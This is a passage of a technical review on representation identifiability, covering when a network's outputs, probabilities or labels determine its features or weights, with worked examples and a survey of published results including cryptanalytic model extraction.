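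Let M be the set of allowed model pairs (h, c), such as all those that a certain architecture can implement. Let P be a property of h, for example whether a photograph and its mirror image have the same representation. Sevetlidis proves that we can determine P from f alone exactly when P has the same value for every pair in M that produces f.

To prove this, suppose that all pairs in M that produce the same predictor agree on P. Given f, we can check whether h has P in any pair that produces f. Every such pair gives the same answer, so the answer depends only on f. Conversely, suppose that some rule always correctly determines from f alone whether h has P. The rule gives the same answer for any two pairs that produce the same f, so those pairs agree on P.

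The criterion is close to the general definition of identifiability and is mainly useful for showing what it takes to refute or prove the claim that f determines P. Finding two allowed pairs that produce the same f but differ in P refutes the claim, while proving it requires showing that no such pairs exist.

Some properties pass the test in every class. If h(x) = h(x′), then c receives the same vector for both inputs, so f(x) = f(x′). Therefore, if f gives two inputs different outputs, every representation that can produce f must distinguish them. For example, if adding glasses to a photograph changes a network's estimate of whether the person is smiling, the glasses must also change h(x). Outputs can therefore prove that a representation responds to something, but they generally can't prove that it doesn't.

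### Appending information that the head ignores

Sevetlidis shows why with a simple construction. Take any pair (h, c) and any quantity q(x) computed from the input. Add q(x) to the representation and let the new head ignore it:

h^q(x) = (h(x), q(x)) and c^q(u, v) = c(u).

For every input x, c^q(h^q(x)) = c(h(x)). The predictor is the same, so its accuracy, loss and calibration are the same on any data.

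Suppose h(x) is a single number measuring the curve of a person's mouth, and c converts it into the probability of a smile. Appending the right q(x) to h(x) can make many common claims about the representation false.

| Claim about the representation | Appended q(x) that makes it false |
|---|---|
| It is compressed | 1,000 further measurements of the photograph |
| It contains only what the task requires | The person's hair colour |
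| It stays the same when the photograph is mirrored | Brightness of the left half minus brightness of the right half |
| It contains no information about the background | 1 for indoor photographs and 0 for outdoor ones |
| Nobody can easily recover from it whether the person wears glasses | 1 for people with glasses and 0 for others |

The construction also shows that an observer can't always confirm from f that a feature is present. If hair colour never affects a smile detector's output, the observer can't tell from f whether the detector encodes it, because one allowed representation contains hair colour and another doesn't.

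### Assumptions that exclude the construction

All this depends on M containing both the original pair and the extended one. Sevetlidis lists several restrictions that can exclude the extended pair from M, including a fixed number of features, limits on the information in h, and architectures with built-in symmetries. For example, a network that averages its features over a photograph and its mirror image has a mirror-invariant representation whatever it learns. Someone who knows the architecture can conclude this without looking at its outputs.

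Even when the number of features is fixed, different features can produce the same output. With two features u₁ and u₂ and head weights (1, 1), the output is u₁ + u₂. Replacing the features with u₁ + q and u₂ − q leaves this sum unchanged for any function q(x). Similarly, a linear head that computes two logits from 512 features ignores at least 510 independent directions, and h can vary along any of them without changing the logits. To rule out such changes, we need a reason why h can't compute the altered features.

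Other restrictions make the conclusion trivial. If M contains only representations with no superfluous information, then the absence of superfluous information is identifiable in M, but this follows from the assumption alone, without using f.

Sevetlidis describes two other ways to make a property identifiable. The first is to add a rule that selects a single pair for each predictor. Training may act as such a rule, since the optimiser, starting weights and penalties such as weight decay all influence which of several equivalent networks it produces. An observer would then need to know the training procedure as well as f to draw the conclusion about h. The second is to observe more than the outputs, for instance by recording h(x) itself.

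### The construction on real networks

Sevetlidis applied the construction to trained image classifiers. He took ResNet-18, an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it to recognise smiles in CelebA, a collection of face photographs. It reached 93.0 per cent accuracy. For each of 39 other labelled attributes, he then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the network's 512 features. Appending the attribute's label to these features raised the probe's AUC to 1.000 in all 39 cases, an average gain of 0.137, without changing the smile predictions.

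This result was certain in advance because the probe received the answer as one of its inputs. The probes on the original features are more informative, with an AUC of 0.973 for glasses and 0.949 for the label "male", but only 0.680 for big lips. The accuracy on smiles doesn't determine any of these numbers, so finding them requires measuring the representation. Even then, the probe results don't show whether the network uses the information that a probe can decode.

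Effective rank, a common measure of compression, is roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, appending 128 random numbers to a classifier's 512 features raised the effective rank from 15.9 to 38.7 without changing any output. A claim that a network has compressed its inputs can therefore depend on coordinates that contain only noise.

He also compared separately trained networks that made nearly the same decisions. In three pairs trained on coloured digits, the networks disagreed on fewer than 2 per cent of inputs. Their representations scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on a similarity index that is 1 when two representations are equal up to rotation and overall scale. The representations differ even though nothing was appended to them, but the networks' outputs aren't identical, so some of the difference in h may come from differences in f.

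### The Waterbirds study

In a larger experiment, Sevetlidis asked whether common training methods lead to different representations even when their performance is similar. He used Waterbirds, a data set in which a classifier has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds against a background of water or land. The background is a nuisance variable, which an ideal classifier would ignore.

All networks were ResNet-18s with ImageNet weights and a linear head. The comparison covered ordinary training and five methods that constrain the representation, with ten random seeds each, for a total of 60 networks:

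- a deterministic bottleneck and a variational information bottleneck (VIB), which limit what the representation can hold
- a penalty on changes in the representation when the image is transformed
- contrastive training, which pulls images of the same class together
- an adversarial objective, which tries to remove information about the background.

For each constrained method and seed, he chose the configuration whose validation accuracy and log loss were closest to the ordinary network's, with tolerances of one percentage point for accuracy and 0.05 for log loss. The table gives averages over seeds for ordinary training and the first four methods. "Background probe" is the accuracy with which a probe recovers the background from h(x), averaged over the two backgrounds so that guessing scores 50 per cent. "Change" measures how much the representation changes when the image is transformed.

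| Training | Test accuracy | Log loss | Background probe | Change | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.375 | 88.7% | 0.387 | 35.7 |
| Bottleneck | 88.3% | 0.339 | 82.1% | 0.278 | 1.9 |
| VIB | 88.8% | 0.298 | 85.5% | 0.444 | 1.8 |
| Transformation penalty | 89.0% | 0.340 | 89.3% | 0.326 | 20.8 |
| Contrastive | 88.8% | 0.334 | 89.3% | 0.361 | 18.7 |

Accuracy varies by little more than a percentage point, while effective rank varies by a factor of about 20. The different measures of the representation don't rise and fall together either. VIB gives the lowest effective rank but the largest change under transformations, and the transformation penalty makes h more stable without making the background harder to recover. The adversarial objective, which is meant to remove the background, reduces effective rank by 32.3 compared with ordinary training but lowers the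 background probe's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

The probe still recovers the background 82.1 per cent of the time in the bottleneck networks, even though their effective rank of 1.9 is close to the minimum of one direction that a linear head needs to separate two classes. The networks' predictions may explain this. Their accuracy was only 55.2 per cent on their worst combination of bird and background, which suggests that the background influenced their answers. If it did, any representation that produces those answers must keep some information about the background, however compressed it is.

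Sevetlidis also points out that removing background information didn't reliably help on the hardest combination. VIB scored 54.5 per cent there, ordinary training 59.0 and the transformation penalty 63.1. But the standard deviations across the ten seeds were about 8 to 12 percentage points, so these gaps could easily be due to chance. The differences in effective rank between the bottleneck methods and ordinary training are too large to be due to chance.

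The study doesn't hold the predictor fixed. Average log loss on test data differs by 0.077 between ordinary training and VIB, which is more than the tolerance used for matching on validation data. The study therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the construction does, namely that accuracy and loss leave much about h undetermined in networks that people train.

### Rescaling the features

Appending q(x) changes what information a representation contains. A representation can also change a great deal while containing exactly the same information. Suppose that the features are x₁ and x₂ and the head adds them with weights (1, 1). If we multiply the first feature by 10 and the second by 0.1, and change the weights to (0.1, 10), the output is still

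0.1 · 10x₁ + 10 · 0.1x₂ = x₁ + x₂.

Researchers often measure the similarity of two inputs by the cosine of the angle between their representations, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), the original features give a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71. After rescaling, the representations are (10, 0) and (10, 0.1), and the cosine is 0.99995.

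| Features | Head weights | Output | Cosine between (1, 0) and (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 1, 1 | x₁ + x₂ | 0.71 |
| 10x₁, 0.1x₂ | 0.1, 10 | x₁ + x₂ | 0.99995 |
| 0.1x₁, 10x₂ | 10, 0.1 | x₁ + x₂ | 0.01 |
| x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ | 1, 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 0.71 |

We can give this cosine any value strictly between 0 and 1 by choosing the two factors. Rescaling can also change an input's nearest neighbour. In the original features, the input (1, 0) is closer to (1.5, 0) than to (1, 1), with distances of 0.5 and 1. After the first rescaling, the distances are 5 and 0.1, so (1, 1) is closer. An image search that compares representations could therefore return different results for two networks whose outputs agree everywhere.

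The last row of the table mixes the features instead of rescaling them. The cosine stays the same, but one feature now has weight 0. Counting how many features the head uses would give 2 for one version of the network and 1 for another.

Limiting the number of features doesn't exclude any of these changes. Weight decay can help select a version if it applies to both layers. The squared weights in the feature layer and the head add up to 4 in the first row and 200.02 in the second. But weight decay doesn't necessarily favour the version we started with. A single feature 0.84(x₁ + x₂) with a head weight of 1.19 gives the same output, but its squared weights add up to only 2.83 and the cosine becomes exactly 1.

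### An earlier debate about mental images

Psychologists met the same problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about what happens in the mind of someone who pictures a room. Some thought the mind uses an internal array much like a picture, while others thought it stores abstract propositions such as "the lamp is on the table". Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour alone can't settle the matter. Behaviour depends on both the representation and the processes that operate on it, so a change in one can compensate for a change in the other and leave behaviour unchanged.

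His proof generalises the rescaling example. Suppose that a theory has a process E that encodes a stimulus S as an internal state, a process T that transforms this state, and a process D that converts the result into a response. The response is then D(T(E(S))). Let m be a translation from the states of this theory into those of a rival, with an inverse m⁻¹ that translates back. Give the rival the processes

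E* = m ∘ E, T* = m ∘ T ∘ m⁻¹ and D* = D ∘ m⁻¹.

In the combined process D*(T*(E*(S))), each m⁻¹ cancels the m before it, which leaves D(T(E(S))). The two theories therefore predict the same response to every stimulus. In the rescaling example, m multiplies the features by 10 and 0.1, and D* is the head with weights 0.1 and 10.

Anderson requires the rival's representation to preserve every distinction that the original makes, and the translation back to be computable. The rival may make further distinctions, as a representation with an appended q(x) does. If the translation works in both directions, each theory can mimic the other. He argues that this holds for pictures and propositions, assuming that a sufficiently detailed description can contain everything in a picture.

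Anderson illustrates the argument with an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and had to decide whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. They took longer the further the letter was from upright. Anderson describes two theories that can account for this. The first uses mental pictures, which the result seems to favour because turning a picture further should take more time. In this theory, a grid of filled and empty squares rotates in small steps until the letter is upright, and is then compared with a stored letter. In the second, a list of statements gives the lengths and angles of the letter's lines, and each step changes the angles slightly. The two theories predict the same response times if each step takes equally long in both.

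In both theories the timing comes from an assumption about the process. A list of statements would allow any change in the angles at once, so changing them in small steps is an added assumption. Slow rotation of a grid is also an added assumption, and Anderson considers neither more arbitrary than the other.

Frederick Hayes-Roth replied that the theorem doesn't support this conclusion. The abstract of his critique, *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), lists five fallacies, including the belief that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories. This objection is strong against theories that lose information. If a description contains only the statement "the cup is left of the plate", many pictures fit it, and nobody can recover the distance between the objects. Asking people about that distance could then distinguish the theories. Anderson's theorem doesn't apply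 to such a coarse description, so the strength of the objection depends largely on how detailed we allow the propositions to be.

Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading critic of picture theories, objected that matching behaviour is too weak a standard. He wanted a model to go through the same steps as the person, and he thought researchers could test this by comparing how long different tasks take. Such comparisons are evidence about the steps only if the model's basic operations are fixed in advance and have independent support. Otherwise a theorist can adjust the speed of those operations to fit the data. According to Pylyshyn, an operation can't be basic if it changes with what people know or want, so if a person's beliefs about an object affected how fast they rotated its image, rotation would need a further explanation.

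Under the criterion, Pylyshyn's demand for fixed basic operations makes M smaller. Fewer theories can then produce the same behaviour, and those that remain may agree on the representation. Anderson had already written that behavioural data might be enough if researchers could justify constraints on the range of possible theories. He saw no compelling reason to accept the proposed constraints, and he answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

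Anderson still saw a use for experiments, because a false prediction refutes a theory together with all the theories that mimic it, and no theory at the time came close to explaining all the imagery data. He also accepted that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice, and that direct observation of the brain could in principle decide between pictures and propositions, though he thought such observations unlikely. Deciding this way would also require matching a theory's states to brain states. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, argues that explaining cognition by computational models is incompatible with the view, held by many, that the two kinds of state don't correspond systematically.

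Like these psychologists, someone who has access only to a network's outputs needs an assumption about c or h to learn anything more.

### Heads that are one-to-one

Sevetlidis gives an example of an assumption that lets an observer infer a property of the representation from the outputs. Let g be a transformation of the input, such as mirroring a photograph, and suppose that the head c is one-to-one, giving a different output for each representation that occurs. If f(g(x)) = f(x), then c(h(g(x))) = c(h(x)), and so h(g(x)) = h(x) because c is one-to-one. The converse holds for any head. The observer can therefore test whether the representation is invariant by mirroring photographs and checking whether the outputs change.

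Assuming that the head is one-to-one excludes appended information that the head ignores. If two photographs have the same h(x) but different values of q(x), the extended head gives them the same output despite their different representations, so it isn't one-to-one. Under this assumption, two inputs share a representation exactly when f gives them the same output, but f still doesn't determine how far apart different representations are. For instance, a network whose only feature is u and whose head returns u has the same output as one whose feature is u³ and whose head takes the cube root.

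The argument also requires exact outputs. If c multiplies a single feature by 0.001, a change of 1 in the feature changes the output by only 0.001. An observer who sees outputs rounded to two decimal places could easily conclude, wrongly, that h is invariant.

Decisions are a far more severe form of rounding. A head that reports one of K classes has only K possible outputs, so it can be one-to-one only if h takes at most K values. In that case, h just relabels the decision and contains no further information. The features of a neural network normally take a vast number of values, so the one-to-one assumption almost always fails when the observer sees only decisions.

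Suppose h(x) is the log-odds of "cat", which is 3 for a photograph and 1 for its mirror image. The network classifies both as "cat". Mirroring could change the representation h(x) in this way for every photograph without ever changing a decision.

Exact probabilities don't help much in recovering the features when there are only two classes and many features. A linear head reduces 512 features to one log-odds value, and countless feature vectors share each value. But with more classes than features, a linear head can be one-to-one. The probabilities of 1,000 classes determine 999 independent logit differences, which can be enough to recover 512 features if the observer knows the head's weights.

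## Theory and reconstruction tests: when outputs do determine features or weights

Exact probabilities can determine most of a representation even if the observer doesn't know the head's weights. This requires a linear head and more classes than features. Roeder, Metz and Kingma prove this in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* for ordinary image classifiers and for language models, which treat each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) as a class.

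### From log-ratios to a matrix

Suppose the representation h(x) has d features, and the head stores a vector w_y of d weights for each class y. The logit of y is the weighted sum h(x)·w_y, so the softmax gives

p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·w_y) / Σ_k exp(h(x)·w_k).

If we divide the probability of class a by that of class b, the sum cancels. Taking the logarithm leaves

log(p(a | x)/p(b | x)) = (w_a − w_b)·h(x).

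Now suppose that a second model, with representation h′ and weights w′, gives the same probabilities for every input. The left side is then the same for both models, so

(w_a − w_b)·h(x) = (w′_a − w′_b)·h′(x).

Each pair of classes gives one such linear equation. Choose d pairs and write the difference vectors as the rows of two square matrices, L for the first model and L′ for the second. The d equations become L h(x) = L′ h′(x), and if L is invertible,

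h(x) = L⁻¹L′ h′(x) = A h′(x).

The matrix A depends only on the two heads, so it is the same for every input. If L′ is invertible too, then so is A, and each representation is a fixed linear transformation of the other. Roeder, Metz and Kingma require both L and L′ to be invertible and call this the diversity condition. If the heads add a constant to each logit, the representations can differ by a constant vector as well.

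For example, take two features and three classes with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). An input with h(x) = (2, 1) gets logits 2, 1 and 0. A second model with weights (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0) gives the same logits if h′(x) = (1, 1). It matches the first model's logits on every input only if its features are h₁ − h₂ and h₂.

The theorem rules out appending a quantity that the head ignores. Such a quantity would have weight 0 for every class, so every row of L would have a 0 in that position and L wouldn't be invertible. The theorem also implies that a linear probe works equally well on both models, because any weighted sum of the features in h is also a weighted sum of the features in h′. But A can rescale and mix features, so the probabilities don't determine cosines, nearest neighbours or individual features.

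### Counting classes

With K classes, we can compute every difference w_a − w_b from the K − 1 differences between one fixed class and the others, so at most K − 1 of the equations are independent. The table applies this count to a representation with 512 features.

| Classes | Combinations of features that the probabilities can fix | Directions left free |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 511 |
| 10 | 9 | 503 |
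| 100 | 99 | 413 |
| 513 or more | 512 | 0 |

Having enough classes isn't quite sufficient, because the weight vectors could all lie in a smaller subspace. Roeder, Metz and Kingma point out that random initial weights avoid this with probability 1. Training could still bring the vectors close to a smaller subspace, and then small errors in the probabilities would cause large errors in the inferred features.

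Language models have far more classes than features. The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, chooses among about 50,000 tokens and has 768 features. An observer could work out the number of features, d, from the probabilities. In a table of the log-ratios with a row for each input and a column for each token, the rank (the number of linearly independent columns) is at most d. It equals d if the representations and the weight differences both span all d dimensions.

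Decisions don't supply these equations, however many classes there are. If a model reports only its most probable token a, we learn that (w_a − w_b)·h(x) is positive for every other token b, but not how large it is. Multiplying h(x) by any positive function k(x) multiplies all logits at x by the same number and leaves the decision unchanged, as in the two-class case. If a model instead draws its tokens at random, we can estimate its probabilities from many draws, but measuring a probability of one in a billion takes billions of draws.

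### Tests on trained networks

Roeder, Metz and Kingma used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to test how closely real networks match this result. CCA takes two representations and finds the weighted sums of features in one that correlate most strongly with weighted sums in the other. The mean correlation is 1 if the representations are linear transformations of each other and 0 if they are unrelated.

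In a simulation with two features and 18 classes, two networks started from different random weights, and the mean correlation approached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. For networks that learned to match patches of CIFAR-10 images, the correlation rose with the amount of data and with the number of hidden units, which ranged from 64 to 8,192.

They also compared four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The representations in the last layer were more similar across models than those in three earlier layers, to which the theorem doesn't apply. This fits the theorem but doesn't test it directly, because the four models have different numbers of features and don't give identical probabilities.

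### Properties that all equivalent language models share

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models with different numbers of features and drops the diversity condition. It separates the part of each representation that affects the log-ratios from the part that doesn't. Two models give the same probabilities exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their representations that affect the log-ratios, and a matching invertible map relates the corresponding parts of their heads. The parts with no effect can differ in any way. All models with the same probabilities therefore have the same effective complexity, the paper's term for the dimension of the part that affects the log-ratios.

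Some geometric facts about a language model turn out to be facts about its probabilities. Researchers have often found that the difference between the weight vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest". Marconato and colleagues show that the parts of these differences that matter are parallel exactly when some nonzero number β satisfies

log(p(easy)/p(easiest)) = β·log(p(lucky)/p(luckiest))

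for every preceding text. With β = 1, any text that makes "easiest" ten times as probable as "easy" must also make "luckiest" ten times as probable as "lucky". An observer could check this without seeing the weights.

They prove a similar result about probes. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" when "Is the text written in English?" is appended to a text. In some models, a linear probe on the representation of the text alone can predict the probabilities of these answers. If this follows from a linear relation between only the parts that matter in the representations with and without the question, then either all models with the same probabilities have this property or none do. Finding out which still requires examining one model.

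Linear patterns are more common than the theorem can explain. Researchers often see parallel differences when they plot whole representations, even though the parts that the head ignores could distort these plots without changing any probability. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may hold in these models, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours some of the equivalent models over others. Their theorem also requires a shared vocabulary and exactly equal probabilities, which separately trained models almost never have.

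### Nearly equal probabilities

Two models can give nearly equal probabilities even when their representations are not nearly linear transformations of each other, as a small example shows. Suppose each model has two features and four classes. It represents every photograph of a class by the same point on a circle of radius 1, and the weight vector of that class points in the same direction and has length 10. Model 1 places the classes a quarter turn apart in the order car, truck, ship, horse. Model 2 swaps ship and horse. The two models give the following probabilities for a photograph of a car.

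| Class | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.99991 | 0.99991 |
| Truck | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| Ship | 0.000000002 | 0.000045 |
| Horse | 0.000045 | 0.000000002 |

Model 1 gives "horse" about 22,000 times the probability it gives "ship", and model 2 does the reverse. This reversal hardly affects the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is only 0.00045, because the divergence weights each class by its probability and both classes are unlikely. But the theorem depends on the log-ratios between unlikely classes as much as on any others.

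No matrix turns one representation into the other, because any matrix that keeps the points for car and truck in place keeps every point in place, and the point for ship has moved by a quarter turn. The mean canonical correlation is 0.5 because one combination of the features matches perfectly and the other doesn't match at all. Doubling the length of the weight vectors lowers the KL divergence to 0.00000004 without changing either representation.

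Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that if there are more classes than features, two models can have very different representations at any positive KL divergence between their output distributions, however small. In one of their constructions, increasing the length of the weight vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while the mean correlation never exceeded 0.001. Two such models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible log loss.

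They found something similar in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with two features. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network, and between cars and horses in another. Test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean correlation was only 0.55. But the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so, like the Waterbirds study, the experiment compares networks with similar performance rather than nearly equal probabilities.

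A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, first shift each model's logits so that they sum to 0 at every input, which doesn't change the probabilities. They then take D², the mean squared distance between the two models' logits. If μ is the variance of the logits in the weakest of the d directions in which they vary, then

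mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − D²/(dμ).

In the example with four classes, D² is 200 and μ is 100, so the bound is 0 and guarantees nothing. A small KL divergence makes D² small only if no class has a very low probability. When all probabilities are at least τ, the theorem gives D² ≤ (4(log τ)²/τ) × KL. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 0.00002. For τ = 0.00001, the factor multiplying the KL divergence is about 53 million.

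This matters for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to minimise the KL divergence and others to minimise the absolute differences between logits. On a synthetic task, both types classified 99.9 per cent of inputs correctly, but their mean correlation with the teacher was 0.580 for the KL students and 0.999 for the logit students. On CIFAR-100, the KL students had an accuracy of 48.0 per cent and a correlation of 0.515, compared with 49.2 per cent and 0.767 for the logit students.

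On images of birds with 33 possible attributes, such as crest colour, linear probes barely beat chance on the KL students, but on the students trained on logits they came within 17 percentage points of their accuracy on the teacher. The students trained on logits also had a lower KL divergence on both the bird images and the synthetic task, so some of the difference may come from matching the teacher's outputs more closely overall.

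### Earlier layers

All these results concern the layer just before a linear head. For an earlier layer, the rest of the network acts as a nonlinear head. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) replaces linearity with a condition on distances. If the rest of the network preserved the distance between any two representations exactly, we could read these distances from the outputs. Two models with the same outputs would then have the same distances between their representations, so the representations could differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a shift.

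If the rest of the network stretches or shrinks small distances by at most a factor of 1 + δ, the theorem allows a remaining error proportional to √(2δ + δ²), so a distortion of only 1 per cent allows an error of 0.14 times the theorem's constant. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test, though some common training techniques push networks towards it. Classifiers seem unlikely to meet it closely, because they have to give nearly the same output for very different photographs of cats.

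### When the function determines the weights

The counts by class assume that h can be any function. If the observer knows the type and size of the neural network that computes the output, even a single score can reveal far more.

The earliest results concern smooth activation functions, as Grillo and Montúfar recount in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026). In 1992, Héctor Sussmann studied networks with sigmoidal units and gave conditions under which the smallest network that computes a function is unique, apart from some simple changes such as reordering its units. Larger networks can have redundant weights. For instance, if two hidden units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output. In 1994, Charles Fefferman proved a similar result for deep networks with tanh units. Under a few conditions that most weights satisfy, the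 function determines the number of layers, the number of units in each layer and all the weights, except for the order of the units and some sign flips. Signs can flip because tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), which makes 3·tanh(2x + 1) equal to −3·tanh(−2x − 1).

ReLU networks allow rescaling instead of sign flips. For example, 2·max(0, 3x − 6) equals 6·max(0, x − 2), and in general we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by any positive number if we divide its outgoing weights by the same number. Some ReLU networks also have hidden symmetries, which are changes to the weights that preserve the function but aren't reorderings or rescalings. For any number a,

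max(0, x − a) − max(0, a − x) + a = x.

The network outputs x for every input x. Its two hidden ReLU units both switch on or off at x = a, but their kinks cancel, so the output doesn't reveal a. Both units are necessary, because the output of a network with only one ReLU unit is constant on one side of the kink and can't equal x everywhere.

Grillo and Montúfar prove that if the input and all hidden layers of a ReLU network have a width of at least two, there is an open set of weight and bias settings that the network's function determines up to reordering and rescaling the hidden units. Because the set is open, any sufficiently small change to one of these settings gives another setting in the set. At these settings, the number of independent ways to change the function is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden units, since each hidden unit can be rescaled without changing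 the function. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output has nine weights and biases, so there are seven independent ways to change its function.

Grillo and Montúfar also construct open sets of settings that are not identifiable because they have hidden symmetries, even though no unit can be removed from the network. If we draw weights at random, both kinds of setting can have positive probability, so we have to check a trained network before applying the theorem to it. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023) gives a sufficient condition for identifiability. When it holds, the network's outputs on a suitable subset of inputs determine its weights up to reordering and rescaling.

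If a network with one log-odds output has identifiable weights, that output determines all of its hidden units up to order and scale, including all 512 in a last hidden layer of that width. In the count for two classes, the output determined only one combination of features because h was unrestricted. The other 511 features could be replaced with arbitrary functions, but most of these replacements would no longer give a ReLU network of the same size.

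Nearly equal outputs also don't guarantee similar weights. Three ReLU units can together produce a tent-shaped bump with height 0.001 and slopes of 1,000 and −1,000. This function is everywhere within 0.001 of the output of a network whose weights are all 0, but no network with small weights can produce such steep slopes. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a general result of this kind for networks with at least three units in the first hidden layer.

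### What kinks reveal

A ReLU network's output consists of linear pieces, and its slope changes where a hidden unit switches on or off. For example, the first-layer unit 2·max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) contributes nothing to the gradient where x₁ + x₂ < 1 and contributes (2, 2) where x₁ + x₂ > 1. The position of the boundary determines the unit's incoming weights and constant up to a common factor, and the jump in the gradient determines how strongly the unit affects the output.

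The kink alone doesn't show on which side the unit is active. The unit 2·max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) is active on the other side but has the same kink and the same jump, because it differs from the original only by a linear function. An observer has to combine information from several parts of the function to find the active side. This step is called sign recovery.

Units in later layers produce kinks along bent surfaces. The input to a second-layer unit changes slope wherever a first-layer unit switches, so the surface where the second-layer unit switches bends there. These bends can show which units are connected and how strongly.

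With decisions alone, only the decision boundary is visible. It also consists of flat pieces, and it can bend where it crosses the surface on which a hidden unit switches. Consider the score

s = x₂ − 3 + 2·max(0, x₁ − 1),

which has a boundary that runs level at x₂ = 3 until x₁ = 1 and then slopes down. The corner at (1, 3) shows that a hidden unit switches there, but it doesn't show where else the unit switches. The score

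s′ = x₂ − 3 + max(0, 4x₁ + x₂ − 7)

gives the same decision at every input, yet its unit switches along the line 4x₁ + x₂ = 7 instead of x₁ = 1. The two lines meet at (1, 3). If the boundary crossed the unit's line at a second point, the observer could tell the units apart, because two points determine a line.

Some hidden units have no effect on the decisions. If a later layer turns s into s + max(0, s − 5), the extra unit is active only when s > 5, where the input is already in class 1, so it raises the score without changing its sign.

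### Reconstruction from numerical outputs

Researchers have turned these ideas into algorithms that reconstruct networks by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. They usually ask whether an algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives polynomial-time algorithms for networks of depth two and many networks of depth three. It assumes that the weights are in general position, which excludes special coincidences among them. Most networks of depth three qualify if the first layer is smaller than both the input and the second layer. Earlier polynomial-time results covered only depth two and needed stronger assumptions.

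*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) presents the first polynomial-time algorithm for extracting the weights of deeper ReLU networks, assuming that the observer sees the exact logits. Sign recovery on a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers took about 30 minutes. The paper leaves transformers, the architecture behind most language models, as an open problem. Text is also harder to work with because an observer can't change a word by a tiny amount to measure a slope.

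### Reconstruction from class labels

The same paper lists reconstruction from decisions as an open problem. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) propose the first method that in theory recovers an equivalent ReLU network from class labels alone. They tested it on several networks, including some trained on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Recovering a network with 100,000 parameters (weights and constants) took several hours on a single processor core.

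*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) claims the first polynomial-time method for this case. It reports recovering all of the roughly one million parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with about 1,000 hidden units. The experiment was a proof of concept that demonstrated each element of the method, and the paper leaves a complete implementation without access to the network's internals to future work. The running-time claim is also disputed, as the title of *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) indicates.

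The amount of information in each output sets a minimum number of queries. A label from ten classes carries at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. Guaranteed recovery of 100,000 independent parameters to 20 bits each requires two million bits, or at least about 600,000 labels. For a million parameters, the minimum is about six million. Ten 64-bit logits carry up to 640 bits, which lowers the minimum for 100,000 parameters to 3,125 queries. Actual methods need more because most queries reveal much less than the maximum.

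These networks are small by current standards (the largest GPT-2 already had about 1.5 billion parameters). They also used ReLUs, and the observer could choose inputs freely and, in the earlier work, see unrounded outputs. Rounding can hide a small change in slope, and limits on inputs may prevent the observer from reaching the kinks.

### Why this is compatible with many scores

Decisions at one threshold determine the score only up to multiplication by a positive function k(x). Labels can still reveal a ReLU network's weights because a ReLU network of the given size can't compute most of these scores. For instance, multiplying a piecewise linear score by 1 + x₁² produces curved pieces, which no ReLU network can compute. In the terms of Sevetlidis's criterion, knowing the architecture makes the set M of allowed models much smaller.

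Some alternatives remain even in the smaller set. Multiplying all the head's weights and constants by 7, like temperature scaling, changes the confidence but no decision. Labels therefore can't determine the score's overall scale, even when they determine every hidden unit up to order and scale. The score s + max(0, s − 5) needs an additional unit, so fixing the network's size may exclude it, but an observer who doesn't know the size can't rule it out.

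## Controlled cases: networks that behave alike and differ inside

For most networks, nobody can list all the weight settings that solve a given task. Linear networks are an exception. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) used them to work out how much a representation can vary while the network does its task as well as possible.

### All the solutions of a linear network

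Their network has two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, and no nonlinear units. The representation is h(x) = W₁x, and the head multiplies it by W₂, so the output is W₂W₁x. Training minimises the mean squared error. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input or the output, whichever is narrower, the weights with the lowest possible error are exactly those that satisfy

W₂W₁Σ_xx = Σ_yx,

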